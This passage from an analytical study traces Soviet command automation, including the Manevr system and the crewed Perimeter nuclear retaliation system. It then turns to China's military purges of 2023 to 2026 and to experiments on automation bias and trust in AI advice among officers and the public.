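Even with one-man command, the Soviet army automated slowly. State tests of Manevr ended in November 1981, and the army adopted the part for divisions and regiments in December 1982, more than eighteen years after the decree. *Manevr / Manevr-M*, an entry in an online reference on military equipment, lists 12 complete sets for the Soviet army between 1981 and 1986. The army had around 200 divisions, though many were only partly manned.

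Technology explains much of the delay. Even Military Review's admiring account says the Soviet Union lagged significantly in computers, communications and software, and the designers could use only domestic parts. The machines had to work from −50 °C to +50 °C, in tracked vehicles, next to as many as seven radio sets that interfered with one another. The project also involved more than 500 organisations, which no doubt slowed it further.

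Soviet officers who wanted better automation saw the weaknesses early. In another article that the CIA (1976) translated, the writers attack a cheaper proposal built around the Minsk-22 computer, because staff would still collect, organise and enter the information by hand. Since that was the slow part of the job, they thought the system would solve none of the problems of troop control. In *A System for the Collection, Processing, and Transmission of Information*, Abramov and Savelyev (1978) draw on experience in the Leningrad Military District to argue that the army should train people before it begins to automate.

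### What stayed with the commander

The best-known Soviet book on the subject, which the US Air Force published in translation, is Druzhinin and Kontorov's *Decision making and automation, concept, algorithm, decision (Soviet view)* (1975). It divides decision making into the three steps named in its title. The commander first forms a concept of what he wants to do. A computer can then carry out whatever he can express as a procedure, such as calculating forces or comparing options. Finally, the commander makes the decision and answers for it.

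The division of work between commander and computer could change over time. A calculation that required judgement in 1960 might be routine by 1980, once somebody had worked out the rules for it. The theory therefore reserved no fixed list of decisions for humans. The Chinese proposal of 2019, by contrast, would have humans decide when to start and end fighting, however good machines become.

The Soviet textbook *Fundamentals of Troop Control in Combat*, translated by the US government's Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), follows a similar order. Its chapter on how the commander makes his decision covers his logical thinking before mathematical methods and automation.

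The General Staff also learned caution from experience. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed Andrian Danilevich, a general who directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy. He said that mathematical models were useful but could not reliably predict a single operation, because they left out the commander's "art or luck" at the decisive moment. He thought the size of forces mattered more over a long war, and he credited the Soviet victory over Germany to sheer quantities of men, tanks and aircraft.

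None of this material gives a machine's lack of loyalty to the Party as a reason to reserve decisions for humans. Where the Party is mentioned, it is cited in support of computers. Marshal Matvei Zakharov, chief of the General Staff, opens an article on the use of computers in headquarters (Zakharov (1975), in *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment and Ways to Increase the Effectiveness*) by describing the attention that Lenin and the Party had always given to organising work. The Chinese officers who quoted Engels in favour of mission command used similar political cover. An officer who thought that the Party was holding automation back could hardly have published that view, even in a secret journal, so its absence is only weak evidence that the Party was not doing so. But the Central Committee's decree of 1964 is harder to explain if the leadership feared command computers.

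### Perimeter and the crew in the bunker

Perimeter went much further than Manevr. The Soviet Union built it to launch surviving nuclear missiles if an American attack killed the leadership. Many writers also call it "Dead Hand" (Мёртвая рука), but others use that name only for a fully automatic version, and this difference causes much of the confusion about the system.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of a system for launching nuclear missiles if contact with the General Staff was lost, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio bunker near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that normally prevent lower commanders from launching without permission. Equipment at the bunker then detects whether contact with the General Staff has been lost and whether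 nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. If both have happened, it forms a launch order and transmits it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles launch without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, a communications rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka about 40 minutes after the first launch. American intelligence tracked the test but didn't understand its purpose. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it can't show how much a human did in the bunker beforehand.

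Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. According to The Independent, other specialists thought the system unlikely but possible when his article appeared. Later accounts describe a larger role for the team. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that it was not fully automatic and that the officers were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply.

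The witnesses interviewed for the Pentagon study disagree about whether a version without the crew ever existed (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Danilevich said the military explored an automatic trigger, judged it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped. Several others said the Soviet Union had deployed one for use only in a crisis.

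Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that sensors for light, radiation and pressure would set the system off and that nobody needed to push a button. But nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, told them that it "was never realized". According to Surikov, his institute's director and Oleg Baklanov, the Party secretary responsible for military industry, had approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

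Both records come from an interviewer's notes, and both men had reasons to slant their descriptions of their own roles. The evidence for the crewed system is much stronger than for the automatic one. If Surikov is right, a senior Party official was willing to let sensors start a nuclear war, and professional soldiers stopped him. That would be the opposite of what the reluctance view predicts, though it is only one man's account.

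Hoffman adds that Perimeter was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders. By Korobushin's figures, the Soviet command treated an attack as confirmed about 14 minutes before the first impact. Sending the order took 13 seconds and readying the missiles took 60 seconds, which left leaders under 13 minutes to decide. With Perimeter switched on, a leader who doubted the warning could wait, knowing that retaliation no longer depended on his survival.

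It is also uncertain what the crew would have done. Some people told to follow criteria would have followed them, but Hoffman reports that others expect the officers would have hesitated before ending the world. A government therefore had reason to remove the crew if it wanted certainty, or to keep it if it feared a false alarm.

### What Perimeter implies about delegation

Perimeter is the best historical support for the centralising variant of the substitution view. It could bypass the missile crews, leaving the last human step to a few people in one bunker and automating the rest. The United States faced the same danger but relied more on people, and spread the authority to launch among officers. Blair writes that it authorised senior military commanders in advance to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

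This fits the idea that Party control changes the form of delegation more than the amount. But the comparison covers only two countries, and survival is an adequate motive even without distrust, because even loyal missile crews could not have received an order from anyone if they were cut off from Moscow.

Perimeter is also an extreme case, because it would act only after the leaders were dead or out of contact, when they had no control left to lose, and they chose beforehand whether to switch it on. A living leader who lets a system move battalions gives up control he still has. The Soviet precedent therefore shows that a Communist leadership could accept a great deal of automation when the alternative was no decision at all, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary war.

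### Where the resistance came from

The Party apparatus punished Kitov, but the grievance against him seems to have come from the Defence Ministry. Ministries and their rivalries were also the main reason the national network failed. Manevr had the Party's formal backing, and its main problems were poor electronics and a long, complicated development. According to Danilevich and Surikov, soldiers rejected the automatic nuclear trigger as unsafe.

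These cases offer little evidence that distrust of officers was a reason either to stop automation or to pursue it. The Soviet army had one-man command from 1942, and its automated command systems still arrived late. The Soviet record therefore weakens the common inference that committees and commissars are to blame if the PLA's systems arrive late. Weak industry and quarrels between institutions can cause the same delay. China's electronics are much stronger today than the Soviet Union's were, but its institutions may quarrel as much.

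### Links with China

The Soviet Union certainly had some influence on Chinese computing, since China's first computers, completed in 1958 and 1959, followed Soviet designs. But Moscow withdrew its advisers in 1960, four years before the decree that began Manevr, and the two countries were soon enemies. Danilevich recalled that for every General Staff exercise directed at the West, three took place in the Far East. The Far Eastern Military District, which faced China, was among the places that received prototypes of an improved Manevr between 1989 and 1991.

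Cybernetics reached China by another route, through Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had made his career in California. He published *Engineering Cybernetics* in English in 1954 and returned to China in 1955 to lead its missile programme. A Russian translation appeared in 1956 and a Chinese one in 1958. In the late 1970s he promoted systems engineering, the study of how to design and manage large projects as wholes, and lectured to PLA officers on its military uses.

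The PLA later built "command automation" (指挥自动化) networks, which link sensors, headquarters and weapons. The name resembles the Soviet "automated troop control" and the purpose was much the same, but this is weak evidence of borrowing. The American army was automating command too, and Military Review credits the Americans with the first such systems. Kania's work on Chinese command networks also names American and NATO systems as the ones the PLA learned from.

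A firmer Russian link came after the Soviet collapse, when China bought S-300 air-defence missiles, whose batteries can work under automated command posts. This gave the PLA Russian technology for assigning targets to missile batteries. It is plausible that the PLA, as another Communist army, also adopted Soviet ideas about what a commander may leave to an algorithm, but this remains an assumption without more specific evidence, such as a PLA manual that cites Druzhinin and Kontorov or a Chinese designer's account of studying Manevr.

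## What the purges of 2023 to 2026 show about trust in commanders

The best evidence that the Party distrusts its officers is that Xi has removed most of the high command since 2023, including men he had promoted himself. But the removals alone don't show whether he doubted these men's honesty, loyalty or skill.

### From the Rocket Force to the Central Military Commission

Xi's earlier purge, after 2012, brought down Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, the vice chairmen who had sidelined Hu Jintao, along with dozens of lower-ranking officers. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow 2026) compares that purge with the present one. Most of the earlier targets were army officers in obscure regional posts, many of them political commissars. The later targets held higher positions, often in Beijing, and more of them came from the navy and the missile force or had spent their careers commanding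 troops.

The present campaign began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. It soon reached two defence ministers. Wei Fenghe had commanded the Rocket Force, and Li Shangfu had run the Equipment Development Department, which buys the PLA's weapons. The Party expelled both in June 2024 for taking "huge sums of money". In May 2026 they received suspended death sentences, according to Singh in The Indian Express.

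Miao Hua, who ran political work for the PLA, came under investigation in November 2024. He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC, disappeared from public view in March 2025. That October the Party expelled both men and seven other senior officers. CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* calls this the largest single purge of senior officers since the reform era began. Zhang Shengmin, the PLA's chief discipline inspector, replaced He Weidong as vice chairman.

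On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. Observers had long seen Zhang Youxia as Xi's closest ally in the military. The Party expelled both on 21 September. The official notice, quoted in Reuters' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, accused them of corruption, dereliction of duty, forming factions and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party".

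The Central Committee, the body of senior Party members that formally chooses the CMC, met from 26 to 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* reports that only 279 of its original 376 full and alternate members attended. The meeting confirmed 33 expulsions, 16 of them of military officers, according to Correio Braziliense's *Xi promove expurgo no Partido Comunista da China* (2026). It also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but it filled none of the CMC's five empty seats, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes. That left Xi and Zhang, a career political officer, in charge of the PLA.

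Xi has begun to refill posts at the level below. In early November, UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum* relayed a South China Morning Post report that identified probable new theatre command leaders from the insignia they wore at the meeting. The PLA had not announced these appointments, and some of the officers may hold their posts only in an acting capacity.

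### What the published counts measure

The published counts of purged officers differ because they cover different groups. The widest is in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, a study by Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) for the think tank CSIS. It covers generals and lieutenant generals from 2022 to February 2026 and includes 36 who were officially purged and another 65 who were missing from meetings they should have attended, for a total of 101.

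Nearly two thirds of the total is therefore inferred from absences, and missing generals sometimes return. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theatre Command, disappeared and then reappeared before losing his post. But the authorities often confirm a purge long after an officer disappears. In February, Lin and colleagues knew of only one theatre commander whom the Party had formally expelled, and the October meeting added two more.

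The figure of about half comes from Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays by specialists. He estimates that 52 per cent of the PLA's roughly 176 highest-grade posts had lost at least one holder to the purges. The Cipher Brief reports this as 101 of 176 officers, which would be 57 per cent, but 176 is the number of posts. Several of the 101 officers had held the same post in turn, and eleven had already retired. Fravel's breakdown by grade gives a slightly lower figure than his 52 per cent. It shows purges in all 31 posts at the top two levels and in 38 per cent of the 145 below them, or about 86 posts (49 per cent) in total.

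Suyash Desai, who helped build the CSIS database, told Singh in October that the purges had removed "over 55%" of top leaders, whom he defined as "three-star and above". A Chinese officer with three stars is a full general, but Lin and colleagues give a figure of 87 per cent for full generals. Desai may have been using American ranks, in which a lieutenant general has three stars. If so, he was describing much the same group as the 101.

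| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, cited by Wuthnow | 43 | Officers purged from 2023 to December 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues | 101 | Generals and lieutenant generals purged or missing, 2022 to February 2026 |
| Lin and colleagues | 87% | Full generals purged or missing (41 of 47) |
| Fravel, in CSIS | 52% | Senior posts that lost at least one holder (of 176) |
| Desai, in Singh | Over 55% | Top leaders purged, probably including lieutenant generals |
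| Communiqué of October 2026 | 16 | Military members of the Central Committee whose expulsion it confirmed |

Xi promoted 35 officers to full general from 2020 onwards, and by February 2026, 29 of them had been purged or were missing. These men had passed the Party's political vetting, so Xi has reason to doubt the vetting as well as the officers.

He also seems to trust commissars no more than commanders. At the grade just below the CMC, Fravel finds that 53 per cent of the purged officers came from the command track. Services and theatres each have one commander and one commissar, so a purge that hit both groups equally would take about half its officers from each. Command officers make up 68 per cent of those purged at the next grade down, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many posts they hold at that grade. Wuthnow adds that the purges reached the Political Work Department,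 the military courts and the commission for legal affairs, all of which exist partly to keep other officers in line. Replacing brigade commanders with machines would not resolve distrust of the people who supervise those commanders.

### Loyalty campaigns and faked readiness

In June 2024 Xi gathered senior officers for a conference on political work at Yan'an, the Party's base during the war with Japan. He reaffirmed the Party's absolute leadership and told them to remove the conditions that breed corruption. Wuthnow thinks the meeting was a turning point in the purges. The Pentagon's list includes 40 purged officers with known dates. Of the 15 purged before the meeting, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the weapons-buying department. Of the 25 purged afterwards, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational commanders.

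Discipline also began to cover how officers train. Wuthnow cites PLA regulations published in February 2025 that punish officers who ignore training guidelines or manipulate results to protect themselves. Inspectors had instructions that year to look for exercises that departed from real combat, and the CMC's rules of December 2025 added to the pressure. Wuthnow also cites a November 2025 PLA Daily article about an army brigade that had been "waiting for alerts on Thursdays". A unit that knows when an alert will come can pass a readiness test without being ready at other times.

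In March 2024, He Weidong called for a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities". Wuthnow suggests that investigators may later have found that He Weidong and his former colleagues in the Eastern Theatre, which would lead an attack on Taiwan, had concealed problems with readiness. The authorities have not published the evidence.

Harsher rules may not produce honest reports. In the earlier example based on Feaver's model, a commander gained 10 by exaggerating his brigade's readiness and expected to lose 8. Doubling the punishment raises his expected loss to 16, so he tells the truth. But if admitting that half his vehicles don't work could also end his career, lying might be worth 20 to him, and he would lie again. Thomas Christensen, a former American diplomat writing in the CSIS collection, expects newly promoted officers to have a strong incentive to send Xi only good news. Lim identified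 this kind of reporting as a danger to AI systems.

### Corruption, loyalty, networks or readiness

Desai considers corruption the most likely cause of the purges. He argues that the PLA gained a great deal of commercial freedom before Xi took power, and that corruption eventually damaged its ability to fight. He doubts that Taiwan or factional rivalry explains the purges, because they have hit every theatre command and every faction.

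Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a "red herring". He writes that nearly every senior officer has paid, taken or tolerated bribes, so bribery can't explain why Xi removed Zhang in particular. He gives more weight to the charge that Zhang trampled on the Chairman Responsibility System. Xi may have seen Zhang as a political threat, or taken slow progress towards his military goals as a sign of disloyalty. Christensen thinks these explanations overlap so much that choosing between them may be pointless.

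John Culver of the Brookings Institution, in the same collection, connects the purges to 1989, when many senior officers opposed using the army against protesters in Beijing. Such opposition is the kind of disloyalty Paine describes, a failure to defend the regime. Culver expects Xi's campaign to harm the PLA's readiness for a few years but make it more politically reliable, including in any repeat of the 1989 crisis.

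Other analysts attribute the purges to factional rivalry. He Weidong and Miao Hua both served in the 31st Group Army, based in Fujian province, and many accounts describe a "Fujian clique" at odds with officers close to Zhang Youxia. Wuthnow checked this against the careers of the 43 officers on the Pentagon's list and found that 18 had some connection with He Weidong, but only four had served in the 31st Group Army, and most had no career link to either man. A feud could explain some of the removals but not the whole campaign.

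Nye (2026), writing under a pseudonym in War on the Rocks, argues in *The Mountaintop Mirage* that Xi is attacking any personal network strong enough to operate outside his control, whichever faction it belongs to. Chinese officers need personal connections because the formal system works badly. As a young company commander in the 1979 war with Vietnam, Zhang Youxia asked for a battalion to outflank a hill and got it. Nye attributes this to his ability and also to his connections as the son of a founding general. In Nye's view, an officer who does his job well over a long career builds a network that may eventually look like a threat.

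This explains why Xi would turn on men he had favoured, but it is hard to disprove, because nearly every successful general has a network. Nye also says virtually every purged general has faced the charge of forming cliques. When the Party made that charge against Zhang and Liu five months later, Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, called it "unprecedented".

Wuthnow prefers an explanation based on readiness. Xi has ordered the PLA to meet a set of goals by 2027, including the ability to win a war over Taiwan, and Wuthnow thinks Xi is removing officers who stand in the way. Fravel also thinks poor performance was a major factor. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of Brookings, drawing on an argument Czin made with Culver, write that Xi seems to have found almost nobody in the senior generation fit both to keep the army politically reliable and to prepare it to fight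 a foreign enemy.

Career records give this view only limited support, because almost every senior officer has some responsibility for readiness. A political purge could produce a similar list of names. Wuthnow himself finds that a power struggle fits the fall of Zhang Youxia better than it fits most of the others. The official charges don't show which explanation is right, since the notice against Zhang and Liu included corruption, disloyalty, forming factions and neglect of duty.

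On this evidence, the purges reflect doubts about both the loyalty and the competence of commanders. Loyalty probably mattered most at the top, where one man's influence could worry Xi. Incompetence and corruption are more plausible reasons for removing the dozens of officers below, many of whom had no known tie to a rival.

### Weapons from the same department

If corruption in weapons buying was a main cause of the purges, it should make Xi doubt his weapons as well as his commanders. Lin and colleagues report that the Rocket Force investigation covered purchases going back to 2015. The navy has had similar trouble, and a new nuclear submarine sank at a shipyard in Wuhan in mid-2024. Wuthnow's earlier *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* mentions unconfirmed American allegations that some missiles contained water instead of fuel. But the Pentagon did report that the investigations had probably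 led the Rocket Force to repair missile silos.

Xi can dismiss the head of a procurement department in a day, but the weapons that department bought stay in the depots. The circling munition in the launcher example might come from a company that bribed officers to accept poor test results. An inspector can find water in a missile by opening it, but to learn whether the munition's software recognises the launcher, he has to repeat the tests with people who had no part in the purchase. This is a serious difficulty for the substitution view, because distrusted officers may have chosen the machines meant to replace such officers.

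The purges may also have fixed some of these problems. Better inspections could make the next generation of weapons more reliable, and suppliers who have seen a former defence minister receive a suspended death sentence may take more care to report test results accurately. But Wuthnow points out that Xi can't be certain the inspectors have found everything, and the PLA still largely investigates itself.

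### What disloyalty and broken networks imply for machines

If Xi mainly fears disloyalty, he has a reason to direct units without going through his generals. But he would then depend more on the people closest to him, whose loyalty is also uncertain. Wuthnow notes signs of turmoil in the CMC General Office, which controls access to Xi and coordinates the military bureaucracy. A network that bypassed the theatre commanders would probably depend on offices like this one.

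If Nye is right, the purges may increase the PLA's need for AI while making officers slower to adopt it. He expects surviving generals to cut their ties with one another, because any friendship might later look like a clique. A brigade commander who once telephoned a friend to borrow artillery might no longer dare to, and software that matched targets with available batteries could partly replace such calls. But Nye also credits Zhang Youxia's network with speeding up new weapons and bringing private technology companies into military supply. A frightened successor has less reason to sponsor an unproven command system, since he would be blamed if it failed.

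Doubts about his commanders' competence give Xi the clearest reason to buy decision-support software, but he can also look for better officers. Brian Hart of CSIS suggests that Xi may turn to younger officers with hands-on experience of AI and other advanced systems. Wuthnow expects the next generation of commanders to have better technical education than the men they replace, some of whom were the PLA's last senior combat veterans. Nye replies that skilled officers won't use their skills if they are afraid to take the initiative. All three are discussing which people will run the PLA, and none expects machines to replace commanders.

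### How the PLA managed without its generals

The PLA has kept operating with much of its leadership missing. Of 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February, only 11 had permanent holders, while acting officers filled another 23. Chinese military activity around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan still increased in 2025. Desai found that the number of exercises on the border with India stayed roughly constant, though he warns that frightened commanders may have made them more scripted.

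The purges seem to have disrupted larger operations more. In 2024 the PLA began big exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin the April exercise and 12 to begin the December one. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the complex ones involving several services stopped. Lin and colleagues link these changes to the removal of the officers who planned the exercises, but cautiously, because there were only two big Taiwan exercises in each year and Beijing may have had political reasons for the delays.

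If they are right, the purges have done most damage to the coordination of many units at once. An AI system that directs units would do this work, but that kind of military AI is the furthest from use. The December exercise went more smoothly than the one in April, and it came a week after Xi appointed a new commander for the Eastern Theatre.

None of these analysts reports that Xi has chosen AI because of the purges, though Hart's remark about younger officers comes closest. Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, six years before the Rocket Force purge, so the recent removals can't have started the policy, but they may have made it seem more urgent to him.

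The empty seats on the CMC are equally weak evidence that machines are taking over. The Party could have filled them at its October meeting, but Xi may be waiting for the Party congress in the second half of 2027, which will choose a new leadership anyway. If the seats are still empty after the congress, Lim's suggestion that the commission has become largely ceremonial will be much more convincing.

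## What the lack of combat experience does to trust in machines

Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom the Party expelled in September 2026, were among the PLA's last senior officers who had fought in a war. Almost none of today's Chinese unit commanders have been in combat, and they have to decide how far to trust software that nobody has used in a war either.

### The combat record

The PLA fought its last major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam in February and withdrew about a month later. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, writes that Vietnamese militia inflicted heavy losses on a force with outdated doctrine, low morale and weak leadership. Smaller battles continued along the border during the 1980s, the heaviest around the hill of Laoshan from 1984. The two countries also fought at sea in 1988, at Johnson South Reef.

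The PLA has fought no battle since then, and a soldier who was 20 at Laoshan in 1984 is now 62. Its operations abroad have been evacuations, peacekeeping and anti-piracy patrols. The worst clash was in June 2020 in the Galwan valley, on the disputed border with India, where soldiers fought with clubs and stones. Twenty Indians died and, by China's count, four Chinese. Commanders could learn little from it about missiles, drones or jammed radios.

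### The PLA's criticism of its own officers

The Chinese military press openly discusses the PLA's lack of combat experience. Blasko (2019), a retired American army officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, traces the slogans it uses in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*. One of them, "peace disease" (和平病), refers to the habits of soldiers who take shortcuts in training because they don't expect a war. Iain Johnston of Harvard told Blasko that the term dates from the late 1980s, and that PLA Daily used it and two similar terms about 565 times between 2012 and mid-2018. In 2009 Zhang Youxia, then a regional commander, complained that the PLA had not fought for years while there were wars all over the world, and that its gap with foreign armies was growing daily.

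Other slogans express more specific complaints. Hu Jintao introduced the "two incompatibles" in 2006. In 2013, Xi revived the "two inabilities" from Deng Xiaoping's time, and the "five incapables" followed in 2015.

| Slogan | Complaint | PLA Daily articles to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two incompatibles | Modernisation falls short of what local wars and the PLA's other missions require | 120 |
| Two inabilities | The PLA is not good enough at fighting a modern war, nor its officers at commanding one | 169 |
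| Two big gaps | The PLA is far behind the country's security needs and the world's advanced armies | 78 |
| Three whethers | It is uncertain whether the PLA can uphold Party leadership, win when needed and supply competent commanders | 27 |
| Five incapables | Some officers lack the basic skills of command | 163 |

Over time, criticism of commanders became more prominent. The "two incompatibles" appeared in about nine articles a year, and the "five incapables" in about forty. Only the "three whethers" include a doubt about loyalty, and they appear least often. Blasko's counts can't settle whether the PLA worries much more about competence than about loyalty, because he left out slogans that deal mainly with politics and ideology.

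Blasko considers the criticism sincere because units study it in compulsory political sessions and China's white papers for foreigners leave the slogans out. In his longer testimony to a US congressional commission, he adds that the slogans often carry the CMC chairman's name, which implies approval at the top. The Pentagon's 2023 report on China, quoted by the Taipei Times (2023), likewise concluded that the slogans "represent genuine anxieties". They also affect training, and the PLA designed 17 large exercises in 2016 specifically to correct the "five incapables".

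Even sincere criticism can be exaggerated, especially when it is meant to make people work harder. In *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, Blasko warns that these assessments are subjective and hard to evaluate. The "five incapables" apply to "some" officers, with no indication of how many.

Blasko gives the example of a battalion that had the PLA's newest tank but lost an exercise in 2018. Its commander explained that his men had studied what older tanks could do and didn't fully understand the new one. This problem could be worse with software that directs fire, which is harder to understand than a tank.

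### How much inexperience matters

Heath (2026), in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*, doubts that China's modern weapons would make up for its lack of combat experience. In the war of 1894–95, the Qing dynasty had better warships than Japan and lost. Russia regularly held large exercises before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it fought badly. Heath also notes that China's leaders have made similar criticisms of the PLA for about twenty years, which suggests to him that they can accept slow progress. He adds that an army intent on excelling in combat would probably provoke a small clash with a neighbour to test itself before it fought the United States.

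Tirk disagrees with Heath about the PLA's purpose and thinks it is preparing seriously for war. The United States has also repeatedly struggled against the PLA in American simulations of a fight close to China's shores, according to Egypt Independent. Heath replies that such simulations mostly measure missiles, and that any country with as many missiles in the same place would do as well.

That reply implies that the inexperience of brigade commanders would matter less in a short war, if missiles largely decided the first battle near Taiwan. Heath expects the war to spread and last for years, which would make leadership and coordination more important. The American advantage in experience is also limited, because the United States has fought often since 1945 but never against a navy of comparable strength.

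Heath thinks Beijing already uses nuclear weapons to compensate for an army that may fight badly. These weapons can deter the United States without requiring the Party to loosen its political controls. This fits the research on coup-proofed armies that seek nuclear weapons to offset their weakness. If Heath is right, the Party has less need for AI for the same purpose.

### Reasons to lean on software and reasons to distrust it

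An officer without combat experience may rely on software because he has nothing better, which is roughly what CSET's researchers expect of a weak officer corps. He may instead distrust it because it has never been proven in war.

Suppose a veteran chooses the right battery to fire at the missile launcher 85 per cent of the time, a novice 60 per cent, and the software 75 per cent in tests. If the officers choose independently of the software, the veteran should generally trust himself when he and the software disagree, and the novice should trust the software. If enemy decoys then cut the software's accuracy to 50 per cent, both officers should overrule it. The veteran may notice that its advice looks odd, because he remembers battles where a similar choice went wrong. The novice has no such memories. His inexperience gave him a good reason to rely on the software, but it also makes it harder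 for him to tell when to stop.

Software can also help with some of the "five incapables" more than others. It can combine reports into a picture of the situation, propose decisions and work out how to deploy troops. It is likely to be weakest at dealing with the unexpected, where an inexperienced officer most needs help. Wirth doubts that modern command systems could offset the officers' failings at all.

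One argument for distrust is that the PLA, unlike some other armies, cannot check its software against combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, in the 2026 war against Iran. American officers can now compare the system's advice with what happened, whereas a Chinese officer can compare his software only with exercises, which he may know were scripted. Blasko quotes an artillery brigade commander who admitted that he and his colleagues still worked by traditional methods, despite their digital equipment. PLA scientists also have doubts about autonomous systems, according to Metcalf, but these concern accountability and unpredictable behaviour more than the PLA's lack of combat experience.

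Experience of war evidently doesn't protect a military from trusting machines too much or too little, since the American military has done both. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries caused two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these partly to faulty automatic identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

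### Experiments on automated advice

Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean relying too much on automated advice and "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting it without good reason. Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

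Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but don't yet recognise its limits.

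PLA officers could well be near the top of this curve. One part of the index, familiarity, measured whether people had heard or read about AI, and for this part alone the rate peaked at 29 per cent. PLA Daily covers AI heavily, so its readers have read plenty about it even if they have never used it. Placing officers on the curve is only a guess, since the study sampled the general public and its curve combines all nine countries.

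The curve also measures experience with AI, not with combat. A result closer to the PLA's problem is that participants who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. An officer who doubts his own skill might likewise rely more on a machine. Such reliance isn't necessarily a bias, because participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

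Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice, and in those trials the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

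Few of these cadets can have been in combat, so something other than fighting must explain most of the difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, which the PLA could also provide without a war, but they couldn't identify the cause. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores.

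The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. By the study's count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of their trials and the public did so in 45 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust, because the count seems to include rounds where a cadet was already right and kept his answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

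People may not be more careful when they are deciding whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which random advice from a robot reduced participants' accuracy by about 20 per cent. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on Chinese officers. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* describes a questionnaire about trust in automation that Chinese researchers adapted and tested on 818 adults. They could also give it to officers.

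Trust can also change quickly during a war. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. An inexperienced commander might therefore follow his software for the first two days, lose a battery because of it on the third, and ignore the software's good advice for the rest of the campaign.

### Experience from simulations

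In March 2025 FPRI called AI a "combat substitute" for the PLA. The article describes the PLA's war games and predictive models only in general terms, and names no PLA document that describes them as a substitute for combat experience. It mentions PLA Daily only for a warning that autonomous decision-making may struggle in combat. The motive is plausible, and the PLA writings that Takshashila describes support it. But armies that often fight also use war games, so the PLA's use of them isn't by itself evidence of substitution.

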